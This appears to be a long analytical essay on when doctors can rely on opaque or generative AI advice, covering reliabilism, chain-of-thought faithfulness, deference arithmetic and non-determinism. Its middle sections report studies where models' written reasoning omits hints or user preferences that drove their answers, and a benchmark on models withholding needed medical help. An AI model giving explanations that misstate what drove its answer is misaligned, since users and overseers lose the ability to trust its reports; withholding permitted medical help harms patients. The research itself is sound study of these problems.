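Durán and Jongsma defend opaque systems with a more general theory, which they call computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing a system's results if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if the person cannot follow its process. In their example, doctors who use a system called dose-AI to calculate chemotherapy doses are justified in trusting a particular dose because the system is reliable. Evidence of reliability can include comparisons with known solutions and experimental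 data, checks that a result is not an artefact of the model, the history of similar systems, and expert judgement.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot do what its supporters want. Explanation tools often use a second program to show which features of the input mattered to the first. The user then needs a reason to believe that the second program represents the first correctly, and if a third program provides that reason, the user needs a reason to believe the third. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because people can test an explanation directly. If a tool highlights the snow in a picture, they can edit out the snow and see whether the answer changes. But that is a test of reliability, so supporters of transparency still depend on the kind of evidence that Durán and Jongsma recommend.

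Durán and Jongsma do not conclude that doctors may simply do what a reliable system recommends. If an algorithm detected that a premature baby had an increased risk of a dangerous infection, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could believe the algorithm and say they were putting safety first.

Véliz and colleagues reply, much as Zeiser does, that an opaque recommendation can hide value judgements, for instance about tolerance of pain or the value of a longer life. They also point out that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent, saying that reliabilism does not require transparency but elsewhere calling transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

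Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, maintained that reliabilism is a real alternative to transparency and that their list of evidence was open to additions. They also said that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the input data and its quality. This would let the doctor reject a tenfold overdose, or notice that the model was using last year's kidney test. It would help much less with the decision to halve the dose, where either answer could look reasonable.

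Reliability seems enough to justify believing that the model is probably right, but it does not close the gaps in answerability and attributability. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

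### When the model writes its own explanation

This dispute still matters for generative models, even though a doctor can ask them for reasons and many write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before answering. Baum and colleagues required an explanation to cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation, and a model can produce a convincing explanation that does not meet this requirement.

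Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, say that it must identify all the causally important factors and how they led to the answer, though it need not describe every calculation. They discuss a case in which researchers traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a memorised table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is a correct way to do the sum, but the description left out part of what the model had done.

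Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by putting a hint in the question, such as a statement that the answer is C. When the model follows the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions it. Barez and colleagues report one study in which the reasoning did so about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In another study, the figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 59%, so the results depend heavily on the test. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that such tests can make reasoning look less faithful than it is.

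Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a test closer to the doctor's situation. They gave six models 150 questions from a medical exam and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed the concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. In one case, GPT-4o-mini gave a diagnosis for a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. Its answer stayed the same without the cleft palate and other facial features, but changed without the heart defect. Overall, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time, with a rate of 21.2% when the original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong.

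Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible medical reasons. But the test can give a low score to a perfectly faithful explanation. Suppose a calculator halves the dose for any patient with at least two of three features: old age, low weight and poor kidney function. If a patient has all three, removing any one leaves two, so the answer never changes and the calculator scores zero, although it used all three. Several facts may often support a correct answer, which could explain part of the difference between right and wrong answers. The test can also give too high a score, because the models sometimes changed their answers when nothing in the question had changed.

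*Walk the Talk?* (2025) reduced the second problem by collecting 50 responses to each medical question. It estimated how much each fact about a patient affected the answer and compared this with how often the explanations mentioned that fact. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match, but the plausible range was 0.18 to 0.77. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations rarely mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, although it was among the facts that most affected the answers.

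Most of these models are now old. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer ones, all with publicly available weights, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked questions such as how to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and planted evidence of the user's political or moral leanings either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as one that looks up emails. The answers followed the planted preference about half the time. They then measured how often the reasoning behind those answers recorded a decision to tailor the answer to that preference.

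For all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this less often when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. The reasoning also recorded it less often when the model had to infer the preference. Another AI model judged the reasoning, and a second judge gave higher rates for every model but found the same overall pattern. A hospital model that searches patient records would receive information much as these models received the preference through a tool. If a note showed that a senior colleague favoured low doses, the model might follow that preference but cite kidney function in its explanation.

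The explanation the user reads may also omit something in the longer reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looked for hints that appeared in the reasoning of models with public weights but not in their final answers. The rate of such omissions ranged from 38.7% to 72.2% across three kinds of hint, though some answers had been cut short, which may have inflated the figures.

However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A long calculation that the model cannot do in one step is therefore more likely to reflect how it got the answer than a few sentences supporting a yes or no. The doctor's question calls for a yes or no. Yet Barez and colleagues found that 14 of 35 recent papers on medical AI relied on written reasoning as an account of how the model worked.

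People also rationalise, but Barez and colleagues give three reasons for asking more of machines: we can check what people tell us against documents and other evidence, training may teach a model to hide what drives its answers, and it is acceptable to inspect the inside of a model in ways that would be wrong with a person. The first reason also suggests that the doctor can check what the model tells her. Suppose the model writes that the patient's kidney function has fallen below the level at which the hospital's guideline recommends half the dose. She can look up the test result and the guideline. If both are as stated, she has a good reason to halve the dose, even if the model arrived at its answer in some other way, and she can give that reason to the patient.

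So an explanation can be useful as an argument even if it is false as an account of what the model did. But it may omit something important, such as a recent clot that counts against a lower dose, and a fluent argument may make her less likely to look for it. Experiments can test whether explanations help people catch errors.

Herbert needs more than a good argument from the model. It might correctly write that April has less management experience than the other candidates, even though it ranked her lower because of her race. Herbert could confirm every reason it gives and still not know that he was discriminating. He would learn more by changing only the details that suggest her race and resubmitting her application several times, in case the ranking varies by chance.

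## When relying on advice you cannot inspect is reasonable

People often rely on advice they cannot inspect. A patient takes the tablets his doctor prescribes, and the doctor trusts the laboratory's figure for the patient's kidney function. Such reliance is reasonable when a careful person in the same position would act on the advice. What she would do first depends on the source, and a generative model resembles three kinds: a witness, whom she would question; an instrument, which she would make sure someone had calibrated; and an expert who knows more than she does, to whom she would usually defer.

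### The model as a witness

If a colleague tells the doctor that the patient had a clot last spring, she can usually believe it, partly because the colleague is answerable for what he says. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine cannot be a witness in this sense. They begin with the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an act. A person who asserts that a wire is solid copper commits herself to defending the claim and accepting what follows from it, such as that the wire conducts electricity. She must also be ready to act on it. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire has not made a claim, because the child has no idea that this is a reason to leave.

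The argument's next premise is that machines are not responsible for anything. Sparrow's own reason for this concerned punishment, but the argument works equally well with any other. If asserting something means having to answer for it, then machines do not assert anything, and their outputs alone give nobody a reason to believe or do anything. The testimony gap is that these outputs are worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for the machine, and that person often cannot verify them. The gap is easy to miss because somebody has usually vouched for a machine before we use it. On this account, a doctor who trusts a blood pressure monitor is really trusting the people who designed, made and approved it.

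Rejecting the premise about responsibility would not help much. A witness owes people an explanation, but Altehenger, Menges and Schulte grant that a machine does not, even though they think it can be blameworthy.

The conclusion is easier to attack. Smoke is good evidence of fire even though nobody vouches for it. Brandom himself describes a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. Someone who knows the parrot is reliable can conclude from its squawk that something red is nearby, just as she could from a light sensor. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks and accept that someone can watch a machine over time and conclude that its outputs are reliably accurate. They insist only that the observer is responsible for that conclusion.

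Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also deny that models give testimony, but they think we can learn from them anyway. On their view, the meaning of a sentence depends on the speaker's intentions, and a model has none. If a model outputs "A bat is a mammal that can fly", nothing determines whether "bat" refers to the animal or to a cricket bat. But a reader who pretends that a competent speaker wrote the sentence will choose the sensible interpretation, and can learn that some mammals fly. Other philosophers reject the claim about meaning, but even if it is true, a model's output can be useful without being testimony.

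The testimony gap seems to be mainly about who answers for advice, and less about whether the advice is evidence. A pharmacist who recommends halving the dose has to answer for the recommendation. If it came from the model instead, the hospital may have vouched for the model's record of 95 right answers in 100, but nobody there has considered this answer. No one answers for the claim that this patient needs half the dose until the doctor signs the order.

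Sparrow and Flenady think we can only work around the gap, not close it. They want the community that relies on a machine to decide who may vouch for it. That person would normally need a way to assess whether the machine works properly, and standing among her peers, which might come from a professional body or a history of sound judgement. The community could always withdraw its permission, much as judges can overturn a precedent. It also should not leave everything to technical experts. Experts may be able to testify that a crime-prediction system is reliable, but that does not settle whether the police should use it to justify arrests in a minority community they have long over-policed.

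A hospital could follow this proposal by having a committee of pharmacists and doctors test the model, publish the results and withdraw the model if necessary. This seems fairer than expecting each doctor alone to vouch for it. Sparrow and Flenady warn that we may otherwise hold people responsible for claims they could not have vouched for.

### The model as an instrument

If the model is like Brandom's parrot, perhaps the doctor should treat it as a measuring instrument. We trust a thermometer because a technician has compared it with known temperatures, recorded its error at each point on the scale, and repeated the comparison periodically in case it drifts. Calibration means something similar for an adviser that gives probabilities. It should rain on about 80% of the days for which a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain.

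An adviser can be well calibrated and still not very helpful. If the dosing model were right 95 times in 100 and labelled every answer "95% sure", it would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor wouldn't know which answers to doubt. Suppose instead that it marked 80 of every 100 answers as sure and 20 as unsure, with one mistake among the sure answers and four among the unsure ones. Its accuracy would be the same, but she could catch up to four of its five mistakes by checking only the 20 unsure answers.

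Open-ended advice is harder to calibrate because there is no single scale for scoring it. An answer about a blood thinner may include a recommendation, a statement about the patient's kidneys and a reference to a guideline. Any of these could be wrong, and the answer could also leave out something important, so someone has to decide what counts as correct. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper, used a five-point scale written by physicians to score diagnoses. A 4 meant that the diagnosis lacked some detail but the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The researchers counted a 4 or a 5 as correct and had a language model score the diagnoses. When physicians scored 112 of them, they disagreed with the model about only five.

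A diagnosis of a published case is easier to grade than longer advice, because it is short and has a known answer. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) shows this with IatroBench, a test that measures, among other things, whether models harm people by withholding medical help they need. An AI grader found no such harm in 73% of the responses that a physician had judged harmful. A hospital that used this grader might conclude that an overcautious model was safe.

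On IatroBench, the advice also depended on who appeared to be asking, unlike a thermometer reading, which is the same for everyone. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed guidance on safely reducing a medication dose, while a patient with the same clinical problem received only a generic referral. If testers wrote their questions as physicians would, their results may not apply to a worried patient or a tired doctor who types half a sentence.

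Karnatak and colleagues conclude that good average accuracy is not enough to justify relying on a particular answer, because a model can do well on one task and fail unexpectedly on a similar one. They propose three further conditions, and hold that doing well on one cannot make up for failing another:

- **Epistemic humility:** the system makes its limits clear when the user is deciding whether to rely on it, and tells her what to do about them.
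- **Epistemic access:** the user can inspect the basis of an answer and challenge it.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice:** the system does not discount what particular people or groups know.

The doctor most needs humility from the system, since it would show her which 20 answers to check. But an accurate model can lack it. Karnatak and colleagues cite a benchmark on which models that did well on standard medical questions did not reliably detect when none of the available answers was correct. Users also have to interpret the warnings correctly. The paper describes a research tool that answers questions from a library of reports and declines when the library does not support an answer. When the library held about 50 reports, the tool declined 40–70% of the time, and users thought it was not very capable. With more than 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users could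 take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing.

Epistemic access would be too demanding if it required the doctor to follow the model's computations, since she reasonably trusts many things whose workings she cannot follow. Karnatak and colleagues ask for less, mainly that she can see which evidence supports which claim. Checking that evidence still takes work. They report a study of three legal research tools that cite their sources, in which 17% to 33% of queries produced invented sources or real ones that did not support the claim. A lawyer can quickly find out that a case does not exist, but needs much longer to find out that a real one does not support the point.

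### The model as an expert

A patient usually follows a specialist's advice without testing her accuracy, knowing that she is right more often than he is. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether people should treat a highly reliable AI system the same way and considers two answers. One is full deference, which philosophers call preemptionism, where the user sets aside her own reasons and adopts the system's verdict. The other is a total evidence view, on which she weighs the verdict alongside her other reasons.

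The case for full deference is simple. If an adviser is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion will tend to make you wrong more often. The dose example shows by how much. Suppose the doctor answers each question before she sees the model's answer, and that their errors are independent, meaning that a question which one of them gets wrong is no harder than usual for the other. Multiplying their accuracy figures gives the chance of each combination:

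| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 0.95 × 0.85 = 80.75% | 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25% |
| Doctor wrong | 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% | 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75% |

On a yes-or-no question, the doctor and the model disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 18.5% of the time. The model is right in 77% of these disagreements (0.1425 / 0.185). They agree the other 81.5% of the time, and both are right in 99% of those cases (0.8075 / 0.815). If the doctor always follows the model, she is right 95% of the time. If she overrules it in a randomly chosen third of their disagreements, she is right about 92% of the time.

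Lange nevertheless rejects full deference for three reasons. First, the system may not account for something the user knows, and its good record may lead her to assume that it does. Second, it may give her a distorted view of the subject without the hesitation or incoherence that can reveal an unreliable human expert. Third, she gives up her own reasons and receives none she can understand. The first objection is the most serious in the dose example, because it affects whether patients get the right dose. The third is about understanding, since a doctor who defers completely might be right just as often but could explain little to the patient.

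In Lange's version of the total evidence view, the user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations. In the dose example, they might arise as follows:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself. The patient is 14, and the hospital tested the model only on adults.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors. The pharmacy has reported several bad answers about patients who take a particular antibiotic.
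- A human or another system of comparable reliability disagrees. A clotting specialist has seen the patient and wants to keep the full dose.
- The user has reasons that the system probably did not consider. The patient has just admitted that he stopped taking his tablets last week.

The doctor's own disagreement is not on the list, unless she is about as reliable as the model. In practice this is close to full deference. It also seems to overlook that she should overrule the model when she has the same information but is unusually sure. Suppose that when she feels this sure she is right 99 times in 100, and that the model is still right 95 times in 100 on such questions. By the same calculation, the model would be right in only 16% of their disagreements (0.0095 / 0.059). If she is unsure and right only 60 times in 100, the model would be right in 93% of their disagreements. So long as their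 errors are independent, she should follow whichever is more likely to be right about the question at hand.

Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, objects that total evidence views require a clinician to weigh her own assessment against the fact of disagreement but don't specify how. He finds the usual probability formula more helpful but flawed, because it takes the clinician's confidence at face value. Under the formula, a poor diagnostician and an excellent one who start out equally confident should change their minds by the same amount. Following whoever is more likely to be right avoids this flaw, but only if the doctor knows how often she is right when she feels sure. Few people keep track of this, and a doctor who overestimates herself will overrule the model too often.

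Lange hopes that his account will also stop experts from losing their skills, since they must stay alert for reasons not to defer. That seems optimistic if such reasons are rare, because a doctor who accepts the model's answer in nearly every case gets little practice at working out doses. Mishra's procedure would help more, because the clinician forms her own judgement before she takes the model's into account. It also keeps her from echoing the model's answer, which would make their agreement uninformative.

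### What the accuracy figures leave out

In practice, the doctor's and the model's errors are unlikely to be independent. If a nurse has entered the wrong weight in the patient's record, both may get the dose wrong. A model trained on doctors' past decisions may also repeat their mistakes. The table below keeps the two accuracy figures fixed and changes only how many mistakes the doctor and the model share.

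| Mistakes in common, per 100 questions | Disagreements per 100 | Model right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.75 (independent errors) | 18.5 | 77% | 99% |
| 3 | 14 | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 10 | 100% | 94% |

Shared mistakes therefore strengthen the case for following the model when it disagrees with the doctor, but they make agreement less reassuring. In the last row, she should defer to the model whenever they disagree, and all the remaining harm comes from cases where they agree, so she would have no warning of it.

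Mishra uses a similar comparison to argue that a clinician needs more than accuracy scores to decide how far to defer to a model. He imagines two models that are both more accurate than she is. The first is right whenever she is right, and in some other cases as well. The second is more accurate than the first but is sometimes wrong where she is right. When she disagrees with the first model, she should defer completely, because it has never been wrong when she was right, but she should defer only partly to the second. He grants that this could change if the second model were much more accurate than the first. To know which kind of model she has, she needs a record of past disagreements between it and clinicians, and he asks developers to collect one. Most of the published studies he discusses report only separate scores for the model and the clinicians.

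The figures can also be misleading when the patient is unlike the test cases, because the model is the better guide only if it is more accurate than the doctor on patients like this one. Suppose one patient in 20 has a mechanical heart valve, which raises the risk of clots, and the model is right about only 60% of these patients. Its overall accuracy can still be 95% if it is right about 97% of the others. If the doctor is still right about 85 in 100 patients with a valve, the model is right in only 21% of their disagreements about these patients. By following the rule that works for the ward as a whole, she would choose the wrong dose in the other 79%.

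Mishra cites a 2019 review which found that medical imaging systems performed worse on patients from outside the original sample. The proportion of sick patients that the systems detected fell by 3.1%, and the proportion of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell by 0.8%. These drops are modest, but they are averages over many patients and can hide a large drop in a small group.

Even with a good estimate of how likely the model is to be right about this patient, the doctor must also weigh the harm from each possible mistake, which may differ. Suppose the model recommends halving the dose, she disagrees, and there is a 77% chance that the model is right. If wrongly halving the dose would be four times as bad as wrongly keeping it, halving has an expected harm of 0.23 × 4 = 0.92, and keeping it has an expected harm of 0.77 × 1 = 0.77. She should therefore keep the full dose even though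 the model is probably right. If she can ring a pharmacist, she should do that instead of relying on these odds.

A doctor can reasonably follow an AI model's advice without seeing its reasoning if tests on patients like hers show that the model is right more often than she is, and she knows of nothing important that it missed. She should also have made any check whose burden is small compared with the harm of a mistake.

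### When refusing better advice is unreasonable

Ignoring AI advice harms people when the model is much better than its user, though most discussion of AI advice concerns people who trust it too much. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results, published in *Science*, for a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use textbooks and search the internet. The Korean article *Better than a Doctor* (Park, 2026) reports that physicians without these aids managed 22%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

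Nori and colleagues describe an earlier version of the test, in which the physician or AI system began with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near one tonsil. They could ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file revealed a finding only if they asked for it. MAI-DxO had a single language model play five doctors, including one who looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis and one who objected to expensive tests of little value.

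A case can have many possible diagnoses, so the system and the physician can disagree and both be wrong. If their errors were independent and they never made the same mistake, MAI-DxO would be right in 76% of disagreements on the hardest cases, the physician in 9%, and neither in 16% (figures are rounded). A generalist who chose her own diagnosis over the system's would therefore rarely be right.

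There are several reasons not to apply these numbers directly to a hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish whether patients would do better. In the earlier version, the gatekeeper answered in clear clinical language and made up plausible results for tests missing from the original case, whereas real patients forget things and real tests go missing. The study also compared the system with generalists, although hospitals usually send cases this hard to specialists or teams. Park reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

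Another 2026 study, also published in Science, used real emergency patients and found a smaller advantage. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes that the model worked from text alone, while doctors at the bedside can also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. A doctor who sees her patient turn grey and struggle for breath may therefore have grounds to overrule the model, because she has evidence it did not consider.

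Still, such differences do not justify ignoring the model altogether. In the dose example, a doctor who never consults it makes three times as many mistakes as one who always follows it. If the first doctor knows this and has the model on her screen, she resembles John, who threw away the treadmill's booklet unread, because she could have avoided many of her mistakes with little effort. Whether a court would find her negligent is a separate question, but it is hard to see why harming a patient by ignoring good advice is morally better than harming him by following bad advice.

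A doctor who declines to follow a model's advice has a better defence if nobody has given her grounds to trust it. Lange argues that distrust is rational when a system has not been shown to be reliable in the relevant area, and he thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when they should not defer to it. The evidence of accuracy has become much stronger since he wrote this in 2025, but a high benchmark score does not provide the continuing checks or help users notice when not to defer. If the hospital bought the model without testing it on its own patients, the doctor is being careful when she declines to follow it, and the hospital is more to blame than she is for the benefit that patients lose.

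Refusing even to ask a model is harder to defend. A doctor whose patient has had a fever for three weeks may have run out of ideas and be unable to reach a specialist. The model may suggest a rare infection that she had not considered and that a blood test can confirm. Even if it were right only half the time, asking would be worthwhile, because she can run the test before she treats anyone. A recommendation to halve the dose of a blood thinner is different if no test or colleague can confirm it, because the first sign that it was wrong may be a stroke.

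## Non-determinism: what varies between answers and what follows

If no test or colleague can confirm the model's advice about the blood thinner, the doctor can still ask the model again. She may get a different answer, because generative models are usually non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs. How much she learns from a second answer depends on whether the model's errors vary between runs.

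### How a model chooses its next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token it could add, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. As Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, a setting called temperature controls this weighted draw. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is given by the softmax formula:

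pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator covers every possible token, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the model's next token will be either "Yes", with a score of 2, or "No", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" has a 73% chance. At 0.5 its chance rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of "Yes" approaches 100%. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

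The model adds each token to the text before it scores the next one, so an early random choice can affect everything that follows. An answer that opens with "Yes" will probably go on to argue for halving the dose. The doctor then reads a fluent argument for "Yes" and cannot tell that "No" had a 27% chance of coming first.

### Why answers can differ at temperature zero

Even when a model always takes the highest-scoring token, its answers to the same prompt often vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, and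 when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

The order can change between two identical requests mainly because of other people's requests. A server handles requests in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. If the doctor asks her question at four in the morning, it may share a batch with fewer requests than at noon, and the scores may come out slightly different. People often attribute the change to the many processors on a graphics chip, which work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. But when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip, it got exactly the same result each time.

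To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers replaced the parts of the software whose sums depended on batch size, all 1,000 completions were the same.

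Making answers repeatable slows the model down. On a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the method was added to SGLang, a widely available program for running models. A hospital that runs its own model can therefore choose slower, repeatable answers, but one that rents a model over the internet usually can't. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, put the loss of capacity at about a third and note that hosted services don't guarantee determinism. They quote the warning in Anthropic's documentation that even at temperature zero "identical inputs may produce different outputs".

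### How much current models vary

Users can't set the temperature on many recent models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) examined 205 models and found 33 without temperature control, including 27 OpenAI models that reject the setting and five recent Anthropic models that reject or silently ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) requested a temperature of 1.5 from GPT-5.5, which does not support the setting, through a service that forwards requests to many providers. The service returned a normal answer and no error. A hospital technician who sets the temperature to zero and sees no warning might wrongly conclude that the answers will repeat.

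Dai and Fan asked models to count identical letters in longer and longer sequences, to find the length at which each model stopped being reliable. In five scans, Claude Fable 5's limit fell between 328 and 341 letters, but its individual replies were much less stable. At the lengths near the limit that all five scans tested, the five replies were all correct or all wrong only 59% of the time, no more often than chance would produce. As a control, the researchers ran an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at temperature zero. Its replies also agreed no more often than chance would produce, and its limit varied more than that of any other model they rescanned.

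Two medical studies seem to conflict on how consistent AI answers are. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put each clinical decision to 12 models ten times at a temperature of 1, and 11 of them gave the same decision all ten times in at least half of the cases. But in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a system reviewed each patient's medication ten times, and only 27 of 190 patients got highly consistent reviews. An automated grader scored the reviews, but its own inconsistency was too small to explain the variation.

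The difference probably arises because a decision between two options has only two possible outcomes, while a medication review can include or omit many findings. On this evidence, the yes-or-no answer a doctor receives may be fairly stable while the reasons and warnings listed below it change from run to run.

Variation matters more when the system acts on its own output. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested clinical agents, models that can place orders in a patient record system. They ran each of 50 tasks five times with identical inputs. An eight-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 0.7 placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 tasks it placed an order on some runs and none on others, and in 28 it recorded a different value, dose or type of test. Much of this variation was not visible in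 the benchmark scores, because every run failed in 22 of the 43 tasks. The researchers used small models that a hospital could run itself, and they say their results show that such variation is possible, not how common it is elsewhere.

### Other reasons that answers change

People often call a model random when something else has changed. Two doctors who word the same question differently give the model different inputs, so even a deterministic model may answer them differently. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the effects of repeating and rewording a prompt separately in GPT-4o-mini, an older model, at temperature zero. About 24% of its outputs were distinct when the researchers repeated a prompt exactly, and 57% when they altered the prompt slightly. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) also separates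 these effects by asking each question in five wordings, 30 times each.

Irrelevant text in the input can make a model's answers much less accurate without making them less consistent. Akimitsu gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, but on average the models repeated their answers about as often with it as without it. Models without a reasoning mode became more likely to repeat their answers. If an irrelevant paragraph in a patient's notes misled the dosing model, the doctor could ask five times and get the same wrong answer each time.

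The model itself may also change. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a provider's updates may alter results even when the model's identifier stays the same. Akimitsu adds that some companies run models at reduced numerical precision to save money, which also changes their output. Dai and Fan found a more extreme case, in which a reseller offered several Claude models under different names, but all eight they tested made the same counting mistakes at the same lengths. The operator later confirmed that one model was behind them all. The reseller had also been using a single small OpenAI model for everything it sold as GPT or Grok.

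Non-determinism also differs from unpredictability. Qwen3-235B was deterministic once Thinking Machines Lab had fixed the software, but nobody could have worked out what it would write about Feynman without running it. Conversely, a random process can be extremely reliable. A standard test for prime numbers makes random checks, and a number that isn't prime passes each check at most a quarter of the time, so the chance of wrongly accepting it after 20 checks is less than one in a trillion.

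Nor does variation imply error. Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so both versions were correct.

### Two tools with the same accuracy

Suppose a hospital can choose between two tools for yes-or-no questions about doses. Tool A gives the wrong answer on 5% of runs, whatever the question. Tool B always gives the same answer to the same question, and for 5% of questions that answer is wrong. If the hospital asks each tool 1,000 test questions, once each, both will score about 95%.

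Tools A and B differ when the doctor asks again. If she asks tool A three times and takes the majority answer, she is wrong only if at least two of the three answers are wrong. The chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%. With tool B, all three answers are the same, so her chance of error stays at 5%.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on a single run | 5% | 5% |
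| Two runs disagree | 9.5% | never |
| A second run contradicts a wrong first answer | 95% | never |
| Majority of three runs is wrong | 0.7% | 5% |

Asking again therefore exposes only errors that vary between answers. The doctor also has to ask in a new conversation. If the doctor types "are you sure?" below the first answer, the model computes the second answer partly from the first, so the two are not independent.

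Real models make both kinds of error, but some come close to tool B. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), the model Luna Decisions answered 1,271 medical questions three times without changing an answer. Its accuracy was 89.08% each time, so it repeated about 137 wrong answers. Pinhanez and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, general-knowledge questions ten times each at a temperature of 1. It was consistently right on 78% of them and consistently wrong on 16%, so asking again could help with only the remaining 6%.

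There is some evidence that better models have a larger share of stable errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors a model repeats on every run stay as common, or become more common, as models get larger. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two models with and without step-by-step reasoning, changing nothing else. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the larger model matched rose from 30% without reasoning to 49% with it. The chance rose in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so majority voting still removed about the same share of their errors. But an error that remains with reasoning is more likely to recur when the user asks again.

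Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement and correctness were positively correlated in every test, but the correlation never exceeded 0.6. Althoubi reports that in this study GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where at least four in five of its answers agreed. That figure is rough, because students submitted the runs and did not log the model versions. Agreement also does not show that a medical question is easy. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, the models' decisions varied no more on cases that divided physicians than on other cases.

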